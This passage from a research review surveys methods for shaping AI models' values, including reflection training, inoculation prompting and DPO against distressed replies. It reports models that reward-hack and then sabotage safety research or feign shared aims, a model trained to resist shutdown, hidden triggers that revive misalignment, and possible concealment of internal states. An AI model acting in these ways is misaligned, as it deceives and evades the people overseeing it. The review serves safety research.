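OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?*, published in March 2026, reports a much less encouraging result from a related method. Researchers trained one model on 230,000 documents about AIs choosing a good action, including why they rejected the alternative. They trained a second model on the same number of documents about AIs choosing a bad action, and a third on neither set. They then trained all three models, each about the size of o4-mini, on mathematics, coding and other reasoning, with no safety training.

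On multiple-choice questions similar to the documents, the model that had read about good actions did best and the model that had read about bad actions did worst, as one would expect. The difference mostly disappeared in realistic conversations. Both models that had read documents did as well as the third model or better, and the model that had read about bad actions did best on one test of concern for human well-being. The exception was blackmail, where the model that had read about good actions behaved better. On average, the three models were statistically indistinguishable on tests in which they worked as agents.

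OpenAI's researchers suggest that both kinds of document made alignment more salient, which may have helped the models learn good behaviour later. If so, some of Anthropic's gains might come from training on many documents about AI ethics, whatever those documents recommend. Anthropic did not test this with a matching set of documents in favour of bad behaviour. But the cheese experiment is evidence against salience as a complete explanation, because the two copies were trained on documents about the same preferences and learned different values.

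The two companies' methods also differed in ways that could account for the results. OpenAI's documents described fictional choices and didn't explain a constitution, and its later reinforcement learning taught reasoning skills, while Anthropic's taught harmlessness. It isn't clear how much reinforcement learning usually changes such traits. Google DeepMind's *SFT drives Gemini's safety properties* finds that most of the safety-relevant traits in Gemini models come from pretraining and SFT, but warns against assuming the same of other models.

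### Boxed answers and an irrelevant sentence

De la Fuente and Conmy tested the value of reasons in a much simpler setting. They wanted a model to put every final answer in a box, a format common in mathematics, but trained it only on 150 arithmetic and algebra problems. They then asked it about other subjects, such as gifts and technical help. In one version, each training answer began with a sentence saying that the model always puts its final answer in a box.

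| Training answers for Qwen3-4B | Boxed answers on other subjects |
|---|---|
| Worked solutions only | 10.3% |
| Solutions after the boxing sentence | 94.5% |
| The same, with no training on the boxed answer itself | 97.4% |
| Solutions after "This is one question from a larger set of problems." | 62.5% |
| Solutions after "I always put my full effort into every question" | 44.5% |
| Solutions after other irrelevant sentences | 21.5% to 24.7% |

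The boxing sentence made the habit spread almost everywhere, even when the model had not been trained directly to write the box. The sentence also worked in a related model when it could appear anywhere in the first five sentences of the answer. Taken alone, these results seem to strongly support training on reasons.

The irrelevant sentence complicates that interpretation. The boxing sentence raised the rate by 84.2 percentage points over solutions alone, and a sentence that mentions neither boxes nor formatting raised it by 52.2, about 62% as much. The content of a reason can't have produced that part of the gain. De la Fuente and Conmy have no firm explanation, though they note that the sentence might lead the model to treat any request as a problem with a formatted answer. The irrelevant sentence might also act as a cue. If the model writes it before giving gift advice, the model may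 continue in the style it learned with that sentence.

An experiment that compares answers with and without reasons can therefore overstate the reasons' effect. To rule this out, Kutasov's team would have needed another group of honeypot answers with equally long deliberation about something unrelated to ethics. The boxing sentence is also more of a rule than a reason, since it describes what the model always does without explaining why.

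De la Fuente and Conmy's experiment on animal welfare used real reasons. GPT-4.1 wrote advice on questions such as whether to kill a harmless spider, then rewrote it to make the moral reasons more explicit. A "stripped" version gave the same advice for practical reasons, such as moving the spider outdoors to avoid a mess. On new questions, models trained on the moral reasons showed more concern for animals than models trained on the stripped answers did. However, the test scored how much concern a reply expressed, so a model could do well by repeating the kind of reasons it had learned, without recommending anything different.

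The researchers also taught a model to argue for its own survival. Of the versions they compared, the one with the most explicit first-person reasons resisted shutdown most strongly in new scenarios. The comparison group's answers also argued for keeping the system running, but on grounds such as the cost of switching. Reasons can evidently strengthen bad behaviour as well as good, so developers who train on reasons need to be confident that they have chosen the right ones.

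### Training only on what the model would say if asked

In the other experiments, the model trained on good answers or on descriptions of good behaviour. Gurnee and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, tried to improve a model's honesty without showing it the honest action, using a method they call counterfactual reflection training.

The researchers started with 10,000 tasks from Anthropic's reinforcement learning and had Claude Haiku 4.5 work on each one, stopping it at a random point. In some cases it had already done something wrong, such as changing code to silence a failing test. They then added a question such as "What's the most honest thing you can do right now?" To produce the training answer, they showed the model 20 principles from the constitution and asked for a short reflection that applied the relevant ones to the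 task in its own words. They removed the principles and trained the model only on the reflection.

At test time, nobody asked the model to reflect, and it didn't write any reflections. In the first test, an agent looking for software bugs had failed to find one and had edited the code to create a fake bug. The model took over and had to write a progress report. In the second, a hidden instruction told the model to deceive users, for example by exaggerating legal risks to win larger fees. A judge model scored dishonesty from 0 to 1, and the average fell from 0.25 to 0.07 on the first test and from 0.38 to 0.05 on the second. On the second test, the model improved mostly by refusing the instruction and telling the user about it.

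The proposed explanation is that a model reasons silently with representations of words it might say later. To find these representations, Gurnee's team compute for each layer

$$J_\ell = \mathbb{E}\left[\frac{\partial h_{\mathrm{final},t'}}{\partial h_{\ell,t}}\right]$$

$h_{\ell,t}$ is the model's activation at layer $\ell$ and token $t$, and $h_{\mathrm{final},t'}$ is its activation in the last layer at the same or a later token. The derivative measures how a small change in $h_{\ell,t}$ affects $h_{\mathrm{final},t'}$, and the researchers average it over 1,000 texts. Multiplying an activation by $J_\ell$ gives a list of words that the activation makes the model more likely to write, now or later. If the model uses such representations to think, training it to talk about honesty when asked should also make it more likely to consider honesty when nobody asks.

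After the training, words such as "ethical", "honestly" and "truth" became more prominent in the model's activations before it wrote anything. The researchers then removed the representations of these words from both the trained and the original model.

| Test | Original | Original, words removed | Trained | Trained, words removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Report on a fake bug | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.07 | 0.22 |
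| Hidden instruction to deceive | 0.38 | 0.48 | 0.05 | 0.23 |

On the first test, this removed almost all of the improvement and left the original model unchanged, which is good evidence that the training worked through these representations. The second test is weaker evidence for this explanation, because removing the words also made the original model more deceptive, and the trained model's advantage shrank only from 0.33 to 0.25.

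Reflection training is the clearest evidence that learning to state reasons can change behavior. It doesn't show that reasons work better than examples of honest behavior, because the study had no model trained on honest reports for the same tasks. An answer to "What's the most honest thing you can do right now?" may also describe the right action, which makes it close to a demonstration. The method can also overcorrect. In *Inoculate or reflect*, a small outside test on Qwen3-8B, the trained model often disputed users' correct answers.

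### Reasons, better answers or more varied data

Kutasov and colleagues also credit the variety of their training data. They took ordinary chat tasks for reinforcement learning, added descriptions of tools that the model didn't need, and wrote more varied system prompts. When they mixed these with the original tasks, the model improved faster on the honeypot tests, by a small but significant amount. *Reinforcement learning towards broadly and persistently beneficial models* (Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues at OpenAI, 2026) reports that rewarding beneficial traits in realistic scenarios led to improvements well beyond the domains used in training.

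However, Anthropic's two largest differences probably came mostly from something in the answers, not from variety. The two sets of honeypot answers, which led to 15% and 3% misalignment, responded to the same kind of scenarios. Removing the final rewrite from the advice data changed only the answers, not the users' questions, yet misalignment rose from about 1% to 19%.

Better reasons are one possible explanation, but a stronger model can improve an answer in many other ways. De la Fuente and Conmy found that a small Qwen model developed stronger traits when trained on reasons rewritten by GPT-4.1 than on reasons it rewrote itself, but it also lost more of its general ability. Its accuracy on hard science questions fell from about 73% to between 57% and 60% after training on rewrites by GPT-4.1 or a Claude model, and to between 67% and 69% after training on its own. Part of the apparent effect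 of reasons may therefore come from imitating a different model.

An experiment by Li and Wichers's team comes closest to isolating the effect of reasons. They wrote three specs with the same five rules and trained models on equal amounts of data based on each. The first spec contained only the rules, the second also explained the values behind them, and the third, about as long as the second, split them into more detailed rules. Explanations and extra rules both reduced misalignment compared with the plain rules, so much of the benefit may come from saying more about what good behaviour involves.

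Explanations had a clearer advantage against one fault, in which a model reinterprets its safety rules to justify a harmful act. With the plain rules, this happened in 20% of cases for Qwen2.5-32B and 6% for Qwen3-32B. More detailed rules lowered the rates to 12% and 2%, while explanations lowered them to 2% and 0%.

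## Presenting bad examples as requested behaviour

Training a model on reasons requires better answers for it to learn from, but data that teaches a useful skill sometimes also contains the unwanted behaviour. For example, many solutions in a coding dataset may cheat on their tests. Inoculation prompting keeps those answers and changes the request so that the user appears to have asked for the behaviour.

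### How inoculation prompting works

Suppose a training example asks for a sorting function, and the answer just returns the output that one visible test expects. The developer writes an instruction that asks for this flaw, such as "write code that passes only this test", adds it to the prompt of every flawed example, and runs ordinary SFT on the unchanged answers. The instruction is absent when people use the model. The developer hopes the model has learned to cheat when asked to and will otherwise write normal code.

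This method is neither suppression nor reframing training in the strict sense. Training doesn't penalise the bad answer or supply a better one, and the developer, not the model, recasts the situation.

Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025), in *Inoculation Prompting*, suggest that the method works because the instruction makes the bad answer less surprising. SFT pushes hardest on tokens that the model considers unlikely. If $z_y$ is the model's score for the next training token $y$ before softmax, then

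$$\frac{\partial \log \pi(y \mid x)}{\partial z_y} = 1 - \pi(y \mid x)$$

If a token that begins a cheat has a probability of 0.05 after the plain request, the push is 0.95. If the instruction raises that probability to 0.9, the push is only 0.1, so training does much less to make the model cheat in general. The instruction doesn't make other parts of the answer, such as correct Python syntax, more likely, so the model still learns those.

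### The first experiments

Tan's team first tested a harmless case, training GPT-4.1 on mathematics questions with correct answers written in Spanish and in capital letters. The model learned both habits. When they added "You always speak in Spanish" during training, the model later answered unrelated questions in English, still often in capitals. When they instead added an instruction about capitals, it answered in Spanish with normal capitalisation.

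To test their explanation, they taught a Qwen model that an assistant called Bob speaks Spanish and one called Alice writes in capitals. In later training on capitalised Spanish, "You are Bob" reduced Spanish about as much as the direct instruction did. "You are Alice" had a weaker effect on capitals. So an instruction can work through what the model associates with it, though not reliably.

The same method reduced emergent misalignment. Tan and colleagues used three datasets that cause it: insecure code, cheating on tests, and odd artistic preferences such as liking out-of-tune recorder solos. Adding "You are a malicious, evil assistant" during training substantially lowered misalignment in all three cases. Without the prompt, the models still showed the narrow habit each dataset taught, so inoculation had limited its spread but hadn't removed it. A placebo prompt about writing code, with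 no mention of errors, didn't help.

Another paper called *Inoculation Prompting* (Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues, 2025) tested the method on four faults: cheating on coding tests, uncritically agreeing with users' mathematics, writing hostile Reddit replies, and relying on a false link between a restaurant's ambience and its review score. Even when every coding example showed cheating, Qwen2-7B solved more problems properly after training than before with two of the four instructions tested. On the restaurant task, the best instruction recovered most of the accuracy lost to the false link.

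The more strongly an instruction made the model misbehave before any training, the better it tended to work as an inoculation. The correlation was 0.57 for coding and for agreement, 0.69 for hostile replies and 0.90 for restaurant reviews. These results fit Tan's explanation, but the base version of Qwen2-7B was an exception, because some instructions protected it even though none had made it cheat before training.

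Small changes in wording can matter a lot. On the agreement task, "Behave as if the above solution is correct" worked far better than the same sentence beginning with "Respond". Inoculation also made two of the six models more willing to misbehave on request.

### Telling a model that cheating is allowed

MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic applied the idea to reinforcement learning in 2025. Their models learned reward hacking, getting high scores by exploiting flaws in the grading, and then began to sabotage safety research and pretend to share their developers' aims. According to *Conditional misalignment* (Dubiński, Betley and colleagues, 2026), this wider misalignment fell by 75% to 90% when the training prompt presented reward hacking as acceptable. *Neologism Inoculation Prompting* (Africa and Holmes, 2026) reports that Anthropic has since used inoculation in training Claude Opus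 4.6 and as a backup measure for Claude Mythos Preview.

*Shallow Beliefs* (Jose and Stastny, 2026) reproduced the main result with Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct. Jose and Stastny gave the model 103 coding problems with deliberately incorrect tests and rewarded it for passing the tests. Models that learned to cheat became broadly misaligned. When the prompt described cheating as aligned behaviour in this setting, the models still cheated but ended up about as well aligned as models that never learned to cheat. Jose and Stastny note that an earlier replication by other researchers found no measurable benefit.

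They then tried to teach the same view before reinforcement learning, by training the model on about 56,000 synthetic documents that presented reward hacking as a way for developers to find and fix weaknesses. The model came to endorse this view and defended it in debate. But after the model learned to cheat, its misalignment scores ranged from 0.37 to 0.55 across training runs, compared with 0.25 to 0.36 for cheating models that hadn't been trained on the documents.

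This complicates the hopeful results from model spec midtraining. Jose and Stastny found that documents could steer later learning when they created a new association, such as one between reward hacking and a particular ethical view. They found it much harder to override the existing association between cheating and bad character. A model can evidently state a reframing convincingly without generalising from it as the developer intended.

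It also seems to matter who writes the bad answers. MacDiarmid's team added the permission to finished transcripts and ran SFT on them, which did not prevent misalignment. Mallen, a co-author of the Wichers paper, points out that general permission works in reinforcement learning, while SFT seems to need a specific description of the fault. This is probably because in reinforcement learning the model writes its answers with the instruction in the prompt, so any cheating it produces is already fairly likely under that instruction. An answer from another source may cheat in a way that vague permission doesn't make likely.

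In recontextualisation, a related method from Azarbal and colleagues, the model first answers under a prompt that discourages misbehaviour, then is trained on those answers under a prompt that permits it. For example, a developer could ask for code that works on every input, then train the model to give that code in response to a prompt saying that passing the visible test is enough. Unlike inoculation, which pairs permission with a bad answer, recontextualisation pairs it with a better one, so the model practises behaving well even when the prompt permits misbehaviour.

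### Permission or provocation

Anthropic's wording suggests that inoculation works by making the behaviour legitimate, so a model that cheats needn't be a bad one. But the prompt "You are a malicious, evil assistant" also works, and it doesn't make cheating legitimate. A member of the Wichers project commented on the post *Inoculation prompting* that the team had started with the legitimacy theory. The commenter now thinks the instruction makes the model behave worse than the examples in the training data, so training on them doesn't strengthen a cheating persona.

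Riché, Tan and colleagues (2026) provide some evidence for this second view in *Inoculation Adapters*. They replaced the instruction with a small add-on to the model's weights, trained only on examples of the unwanted trait, which they attached during the main training and then removed. The add-on contains no permission or explanation, yet it strongly suppressed the unwanted trait across nine setups. The model also learned less of the trait they wanted. An add-on with random weights did almost nothing. The confidence intervals were too wide to establish how much better the trained add-on was than an instruction.

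Part of the benefit may not depend on the instruction's meaning. Riché and Warncke (2026), in *Conditionalization Confounds Inoculation Prompting Results*, found that what a model learns can become tied to a prompt that is present throughout training, even an arbitrary one. Removing the prompt then makes the unwanted trait seem to disappear, and can weaken wanted traits too. This can't be the whole explanation, because irrelevant instructions worked much less well than relevant ones in Wichers's experiments.

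### Misbehaviour behind a trigger

If the bad behaviour depends on the training prompt, a similar prompt may bring it back. Tan's team had already noticed that the prompt "You write secure code" could make an inoculated model misaligned. Dubiński and colleagues use the term "conditional misalignment" for a model that passes ordinary tests but misbehaves when a prompt resembles its training.

After fine-tuning on insecure code under the "malicious, evil assistant" prompt, GPT-4.1 gave misaligned answers under prompts as harmless as "You are a direct, honest assistant". Neither the original GPT-4.1 nor a version trained on secure code did so, which rules out the prompts themselves as the cause.

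In another test, the training data included 90 answers that matched Adolf Hitler's biography, all in a distinctive format. After ordinary training, the model gave its name as Hitler 31% of the time when a question used that format. Dubiński's team inoculated ten models with "When roleplaying, adopt an unexpected character", and seven of them then gave that name at most 1% of the time. Restoring the instruction raised the rate to nearly 100%, excluding one model in which inoculation had failed. Even the instruction "Never adopt any unexpected characters" often brought the persona back.

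The rise from 31% to nearly 100% is not clear evidence of overshoot, because the 31% comes from a test without the roleplaying instruction. A fair comparison would give both kinds of model the same prompt. The result also depended on the wording used in training. When training used a different inoculation prompt, the persona returned only under prompts very close to the original.

Kwon, Mammeri and colleagues (2026), in *Hidden-State Similarity Predicts Re-Elicitation After Inoculation Prompting*, studied what makes a prompt trigger misalignment in inoculated models. They inoculated Qwen2.5-7B models against five kinds of bad advice. Misalignment averaged 1.2% with no system prompt and 48.1% with the inoculation prompt restored, though some of that increase may come from models simply obeying a prompt that asks for malice. Across many other prompts, the best predictor of misalignment was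 how closely the model's activations resembled those from its inoculated training. Its rank correlation with misalignment was 0.89, compared with 0.67 for similarity between the prompts' texts. A developer who checks only paraphrases of the training prompt could therefore miss some triggers.

A prompt alone is enough to bring the behaviour back, so none of this is rebound in the sense of behaviour returning after more training. Inoculation still trains the model to produce the bad answers. In its simplest form, every bad answer comes with an instruction requesting it and no example shows the model behaving well without that instruction, so the model has to infer where the behaviour should stop. Reframing can therefore change when a model misbehaves without reducing its ability or readiness to do so.

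Other remedies can also leave triggers for misaligned answers. When Dubiński's team trained GPT-4o on insecure code mixed with ordinary chat, it gave misaligned answers less than 0.4% of the time, even when 90% of the data was insecure code. Asking it to format its answer as a Python string raised the rate to 25.0%. Training on 10,000 ordinary chat examples after the insecure code, instead of mixing the two, left a rate of 0.41% under the same trigger.

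After some versions of inoculation, the training prompt is a weaker trigger for misalignment. In a test with deliberately wrong trivia answers, restoring the training prompt made GPT-4.1 misaligned 11.6% of the time if it had written the training answers itself, and 21.6% if another model had. For DeepSeek-V3.1, which learned from another model's answers, the rate was 18.4% with ordinary answers and 3.1% with answers that included reasoning about why the user wanted a wrong answer. When the team deleted that reasoning and kept the final answers, the rate was still only 6.3%, so most of the improvement came from something other than the reasoning.

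Other evidence suggests more lasting protection. *Inoculation Prompting Composes With Alignment Pretraining* reports that inoculation cut emergent misalignment from about 7% to 0.2% or 0.3% in three 6.9-billion-parameter models, and that some protection persisted even when the inoculation prompt was present.

### Hiding the trigger

Africa and Holmes tried to prevent users from triggering the unwanted behaviour. They replaced the English instruction with an invented token, used about a thousand pairs of good and bad answers to teach the model its meaning, and removed the token before deployment. They tested this method on reckless advice about extreme sports and compared it with a strong form of ordinary inoculation that mixes in good examples. When a user typed the English instruction, a Qwen model gave misaligned answers 32% of the time after ordinary inoculation and 0.1% after training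 with the invented token.

Africa and Holmes conclude that their method hides the behaviour without deleting it. When they used each model's weights to search for a trigger, they recovered much of the behaviour in one of three models and about half as much in another. The method also failed against sycophancy and harassment. In a separate experiment, *Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms* (2026) introduced an invented token during midtraining and found that English synonyms for it often still brought out misaligned behaviour.

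Removable add-ons may be safer because the developer discards the weights that include the trigger. In three setups where ordinary inoculation had created new triggers, Riché and colleagues found none with the basic version of their add-on. More elaborate versions preserved more of the wanted trait but left some triggers.

### Inoculation compared with reflection

A small experiment from July 2026 compared inoculation with reflection training, the method that Gurnee and colleagues used to improve honesty. The experimenters fine-tuned Qwen3-8B on conversations in which a user proposes the greatest common divisor of two numbers and the assistant praises the answer. The user was always right in training, but the model still agreed 52.23% of the time when the user was wrong in later tests.

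The experimenters trained the inoculated version with a prompt instructing it to praise the user and agree whether or not the answer was correct. For the reflection version, they took the already sycophantic model and trained it on reflections about what should matter in the exchange.

| Test | Inoculation | Reflection |
|---|---|---|
| Agrees with a wrong user | 5.19% | 1.78% |
| Disputes a correct user | 14.7% | 54.3% |
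| Agrees with a wrong user when told to always agree | 97.4% | 37.4% |
| Agrees with a wrong user under the strongest steering | 46% | 4% |

Reflection seems better on the first test, but the reflection model had become contrarian. It disputed users who were correct more than half the time, compared with 13.2% for the original Qwen3-8B. The inoculated model stayed close to the original's rate.

The order reversed when the experimenters tried to bring the sycophancy back. On the questions used for this test, the instruction "Always agree with the user" raised the inoculated model's rate from 11.9% to 97.4%, and the reflection model's from zero to 37.4%. The experimenters also added a direction linked to sycophancy to the activations at one middle layer. This raised the inoculated model's rate from zero to 46% and the reflection model's from zero to 4%, while the original model's rate stayed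 near 1%. Steering at two earlier layers had much less effect on the inoculated model.

Copying activations from the sycophantic model into the other two raised sycophancy only to 5% after inoculation and 3% after reflection. It also raised sycophancy in the original model. The test therefore gives little evidence of a hidden sycophantic state.

The inoculated model was trained with a prompt much like the instruction to agree, so that instruction is a particularly hard test for it. A model that disputes most users is harder to talk into agreement, so the reflection model's resistance may come partly from the same fault as its contrarianism. The two treatments also came at different times, since inoculation prevented a habit from forming and reflection repaired one. The experiment used one model, one random seed and one arithmetic task.

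A low rate of agreement also doesn't show that a model corrects people properly. *Why Inoculation Prompting Fails on Sycophancy* used a similar divisor task, rebuilt to prevent shortcuts, and found that inoculated models rarely both rejected the false claim and gave the right answer.

### Blocking a concept during training

Concept ablation fine-tuning does nearly the opposite of inoculation. It stops the model from using the unwanted concept during training, rather than supplying that concept. In *Steering Out-of-Distribution Generalization with Concept Ablation Fine-Tuning*, kh4dien, Casademunt and colleagues (2025) first look for directions in the model's activations that seem to represent misaligned ideas. One way is to compare activations before and after ordinary fine-tuning on insecure code, then have a person inspect the text that produces the largest differences. Some of the directions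 they found responded to text about crime, violence or secrets.

They then repeat the fine-tuning with those directions removed from every activation $h$ at the chosen layers:

$$h' = h - VV^\top h$$

The columns of $V$ are the unwanted directions, adjusted to have length 1 and be at right angles to one another. The product $VV^\top h$ is the part of the activation that lies along them. Because training can't use that part, the model has to learn the task another way. After training, the developer runs the model without removing the directions.

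This method made misaligned replies 18 times rarer in a Qwen coding model and 6 times rarer in a Mistral model, although both still learned to write insecure code. Training on fewer examples didn't achieve the same balance, so the method does more than limit learning.

Supplying a concept and blocking it can both stop a model from learning it. When the concept is already present, training gains little by strengthening it, and when it is blocked, training can't use it. But blocking depends on finding the right directions, and the model might represent the same idea elsewhere or learn a different bad generalisation that nobody thought to block. kh4dien and colleagues think examples of good behaviour are probably more effective where developers have them.

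### Other defences during training

Kaczér, Jørgenvåg and colleagues (2025) compared such examples with inoculation and several other methods in *In-Training Defenses Against Emergent Misalignment in Language Models*. They had in mind companies that let customers fine-tune a model and want to prevent broad misalignment without blocking the customer's task. They trained Qwen2.5-7B on insecure code and on bad legal, medical and security advice. The table averages their results over the four datasets.

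| Defence | Misaligned on general questions | Misaligned on the training subject |
|---|---|---|
| None | 18.8% | 35.7% |
| Inoculation prompt | 11.5% | 34.6% |
| Penalty for changing the model's predictions | 1.6% | 19.2% |
| Steering towards "evil" during training | 0.8% | 22.8% |
| Selected good examples | 1.0% | 36.3% |

The best defence lowers the first figure and leaves the second high, since a high second figure means the model still learned what the data taught. Inoculation was the weakest defence in the table, though it did better on a larger Qwen model. The steering method adds an "evil" direction to the activations during training and removes it afterwards, much as an inoculation prompt is added and removed. It nearly eliminated broad misalignment but also interfered with learning. In a separate test of reinforcement learning on arithmetic, accuracy was 38.3% with strong steering,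 90.7% with normal training and 91.0% with an inoculation prompt. The penalty on changed predictions stopped the model from learning a made-up arithmetic in which the usual symbols had new meanings.

Adding selected good examples gave the best balance. Kaczér's team added 5% more data, choosing harmless questions and answers that an aligned model predicted well and misaligned models predicted badly. They left out refusals, which had made replies less coherent. Each score behind the table comes from a single training run, and the tests didn't search for triggers related to the training data. That omission is important because Dubiński's results show that mixing in good examples can also hide misalignment until a prompt resembles the bad examples.

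## Training away expressions of distress

Misalignment that depends on a trigger still shows in what a model writes, so a tester with the right prompt can find it. A state would be much harder to detect if it kept affecting a model's behaviour after training had removed every written sign of it. Distress is a useful test case because some models write distressed text without being deliberately trained to, and researchers have measured both the text and the underlying activations. "Distress" here describes the wording of replies, and none of these experiments can show whether a model feels anything.

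### How repeated rejection produces distressed text

Users have reported that Google's Gemini sometimes calls itself a failure, and that it once deleted an entire project. To study this behaviour, *Gemma Needs Help* (Soligo, Mikulik and Saunders, 2026) gave nine models a series of tasks and rejected every answer. One puzzle asked for a way to make 156 from 4, 6, 25 and 100 without ever producing 150. The models were told that a solution existed, but none did. After each attempt the user replied with something like "No, that's not right. Try again." Other versions used simple factual questions, real user requests, or sarcastic and insulting rejections. A judge model picked out the most negative phrase in each reply and scored it from 0 to 10, with 5 or more counting as high frustration.

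Gemma 3 27B, an open model from Google, had an average score of 1.5 on its first reply and 5.5 on its eighth. By then, more than 70% of its conversations showed high frustration, compared with less than 1% for every model outside the Gemma and Gemini families. Its worst replies deteriorated into capital letters, apologies and rows of crying emojis.

The rejections helped cause this. When the researchers replaced them with neutral messages such as "Continue", Gemma's average stayed at about 1.7, even though the puzzles were still impossible. The model's own earlier replies also mattered. When the researchers hid those replies but kept the rejections, about 14% of replies showed high frustration by the fifth turn, compared with about 80% in the normal setting.

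The tendency seems to have grown during Gemma's assistant training. Soligo and colleagues gave several models the opening of a puzzle reply, cut off before any emotional language. The assistant version of Gemma continued with highly frustrated text 6% of the time, compared with 2% for its base version. The assistant versions of Qwen and OLMo never did. The team had no access to Google's training data, so they couldn't identify the cause.

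### Calm examples and calm preferences

To produce calm replies for training, the researchers added reassurance to the prompts, such as telling the model that finding a solution and proving the puzzle impossible would both count as success. This more than halved the average frustration score in three-turn conversations, but 10.5% of replies still showed high frustration. Before training, the researchers kept only the calmest replies and removed the reassurance from the prompts, much as Anthropic removed its extra instruction before training Claude on ethical reasoning.

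SFT on 650 of these replies, mixed with 500 ordinary examples, did not reduce distress even on the kind of puzzle used in training. The team also tried replies written under a different prompt, which described the model as a teacher who enjoys explaining why a puzzle is impossible and treats disagreement as a chance to teach. This method, the closest to reframing of those they tried, made distress slightly worse.

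Longer replies may be part of the reason. On puzzles with emotional rejections, Gemma's average reply grew from 447 words to 836 after SFT on the first set of calm replies and 1,074 after SFT on the teacher's replies. Because the judge scored only the most negative phrase, a longer reply had more chances to score highly. But the models can't simply have copied the length of their examples, which were shorter than Gemma's usual replies to the same questions. The examples contained more prose and fewer numbers and symbols than those usual replies, and the trained models' replies changed in the same way.

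DPO worked far better. The team paired 280 frustrated replies with calm replies to the same puzzles and trained the model on the pairs for a single pass. Averaged over all the tests, high-frustration replies fell from 35% to 0.3%, and reply length barely changed. DPO's penalty on the frustrated replies may explain the better result, but the two runs also used different amounts of data and different learning rates. A run that penalised frustrated replies without offering calm ones would show how much the calm replies contributed.

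The two replies in a pair often differed only slightly. About two-thirds of the rejected replies scored only 3, and one preferred reply with a score of 0 included the words "I feel terrible for leading you on a wild goose chase". The training data contained only number puzzles in conversations of up to three turns, yet distress also fell in eight-turn conversations, on factual questions and on real user requests. When another model spent up to 20 turns per conversation trying to provoke anger, fear, depression or frustration, the DPO model's scores were close to those of Llama 70B and Qwen 32B. The DPO model showed no loss of ability on tests of mathematics, science and emotional understanding.

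The training did not teach the model to recover once a reply had become very distressed. The researchers took replies that scored at least 7, cut them off 200 tokens before the end and had each model continue them. The DPO model's continuations showed high frustration 38% of the time, less often than the original assistant's but about as often as the base model's. This resembles the shallow alignment of models trained to refuse.

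### Whether the internal signs fell too

DPO could have taught Gemma to avoid distressed words without changing whatever produced them. In the first of two tests for this, Soligo's team repeated DPO while allowing only some of the model's 62 layers to change. Training only layers 30 to 35 worked nearly as well as training all of them, while training the layers closest to the output, from layer 40 onwards, had little effect. If DPO had merely filtered out certain words just before the output, training those late layers should have been enough.

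They then measured emotion inside the model. They sorted about 1,200 tokens into six emotions, such as anger, sadness and joy, and calculated how strongly the activations at a given layer pointed towards each group:

$$E_e = \frac{1}{|W_e|}\sum_{w \in W_e}\frac{\ell_w - \mu_w}{\sigma_w}$$

Here $W_e$ is the set of tokens for emotion $e$, and $\ell_w$ is the score token $w$ would get if the model turned that layer's activations directly into a prediction. $\mu_w$ and $\sigma_w$ are the mean and standard deviation of that score over 500 samples of ordinary conversation. When tracking emotion through a conversation, the researchers also removed a general drift that affected unrelated words.

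They applied this measure to the original model and the DPO model. In the original, negative emotions rose before any distressed words appeared and peaked at about 1.5 standard deviations above normal, compared with about 0.5 in the DPO model. Both models read the same frustrated conversations, so the DPO model's lower peak can't just reflect calmer text.

This is reasonable evidence that DPO changed more than the final choice of words, but the measure isn't independent of the training, because DPO made distressed words less likely and the measure tracks how strongly activations point towards those words. It would miss an internal state that affected behaviour without making emotional words more likely. Soligo's team acknowledge that hidden emotions are hard to test for because researchers have only the text to check a measurement against.

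### The risk of teaching concealment

Despite these results, Soligo and colleagues warn against relying on this kind of repair in more capable models. Such a model might learn to keep anger towards a user out of its replies while the corresponding internal state still influenced its actions. Its developers would then lose a warning sign without removing the danger. The researchers would prefer to prevent the instability earlier in training and doubt that near-zero expression is the right goal.

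They found no concealment in their own measurements of Gemma, and they suggest that its incoherent breakdowns may mean it can't manage its outputs strategically. The warning is therefore mostly a prediction about stronger models. Some of the support for it comes from other kinds of training, where penalising a model's written reasoning can lead it to hide its intent while continuing to misbehave.

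Representations of emotion also appear to affect more than a model's tone. In *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*, Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues (2026) had Claude Sonnet 4.5 write stories about characters experiencing 171 different emotions. They computed a direction for each emotion by averaging the model's activations for that emotion and subtracting the average across emotions. Adding the "hostile" direction while the model considered an activity made it less likely to choose that activity, and adding the "blissful" direction had the opposite effect. Such representations also influenced how often the model cheated on tasks, resorted to blackmail or flattered users.

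These findings support one premise of the warning, which is that a representation of desperation or hostility could plausibly affect what a model does if it survives training. They don't show that training against distressed language leaves such representations in place. Research on people doesn't settle this either, because the evidence is mixed on whether hiding an emotion changes the feeling.

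### A placebo for length

In *gemma-2-9b-it DGS Phase-4 DPO adapter*, the pseudonymous researcher ebt005 ran a small experiment that tested more directly whether distressed words can disappear while other effects of hostile feedback remain. The researcher preregistered the design and success threshold. Gemma 2 9B answered 600 multiple-choice science questions, and the researcher kept the 573 it got right. The researcher then sent the model hostile messages falsely claiming that its answers were wrong, sampled about 3,500 replies, and had a judge model score them for distress.

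Two copies of the model then went through DPO with identical settings. The treatment copy trained on pairs in which the preferred reply was the less distressed one. The placebo copy trained on pairs in which the preferred reply was shorter by at least 40 words, whatever its tone. Any effect that appeared equally in both copies could therefore have come from DPO in general or from shorter replies.

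On new questions, the treatment, which trained a preference against distress, removed 65.8% of the distressed language. The placebo, which trained a preference for brevity, removed 34.2%, about half as much. This fits Soligo's finding that longer replies came with more distress. Length can't explain Soligo's DPO result, though, because those replies stayed about as long as before.

ebt005 also measured the answer margin, which is roughly how strongly the model favours one answer over the others. The difference in margin between hostile and neutral feedback was as large after the treatment as before any training. Of six outcomes, distressed language was the only one that the treatment changed more than the placebo did.

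One would expect this pattern if training removed the words and left the rest of the reaction unchanged. But the treatment removed less than the 80% of distressed language that the design required, so the experiment isn't a clean test. The unchanged margin might reflect the distressed language that remained. The pairs also mixed distress with giving way to the user. In 28% of the treatment pairs, the preferred reply committed to an answer and the rejected one did not, so the training may have affected the margin for reasons unrelated to distress.

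The margin may not reflect anything like distress, since a model that has just been told it is wrong has some reason to become less sure, however calmly it replies. The distress was also mild, averaging 1.4 out of 10 and never exceeding 4, so the result doesn't contradict Soligo's internal measurements, which came from a larger model in much more extreme conversations.

### Training for longer conversations

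In *Consistency Training Along the Transformer Stack*, Gautam, Shah and colleagues (2026) extended the rejections to 20 turns and told Gemma 3 27B that it could end the conversation by typing a command to delete itself. They counted only whether the command appeared in a reply. By the twentieth turn, it had appeared in 42% of conversations that began with real user requests and 47% of those that began with puzzles. It never appeared in a control without rejections.

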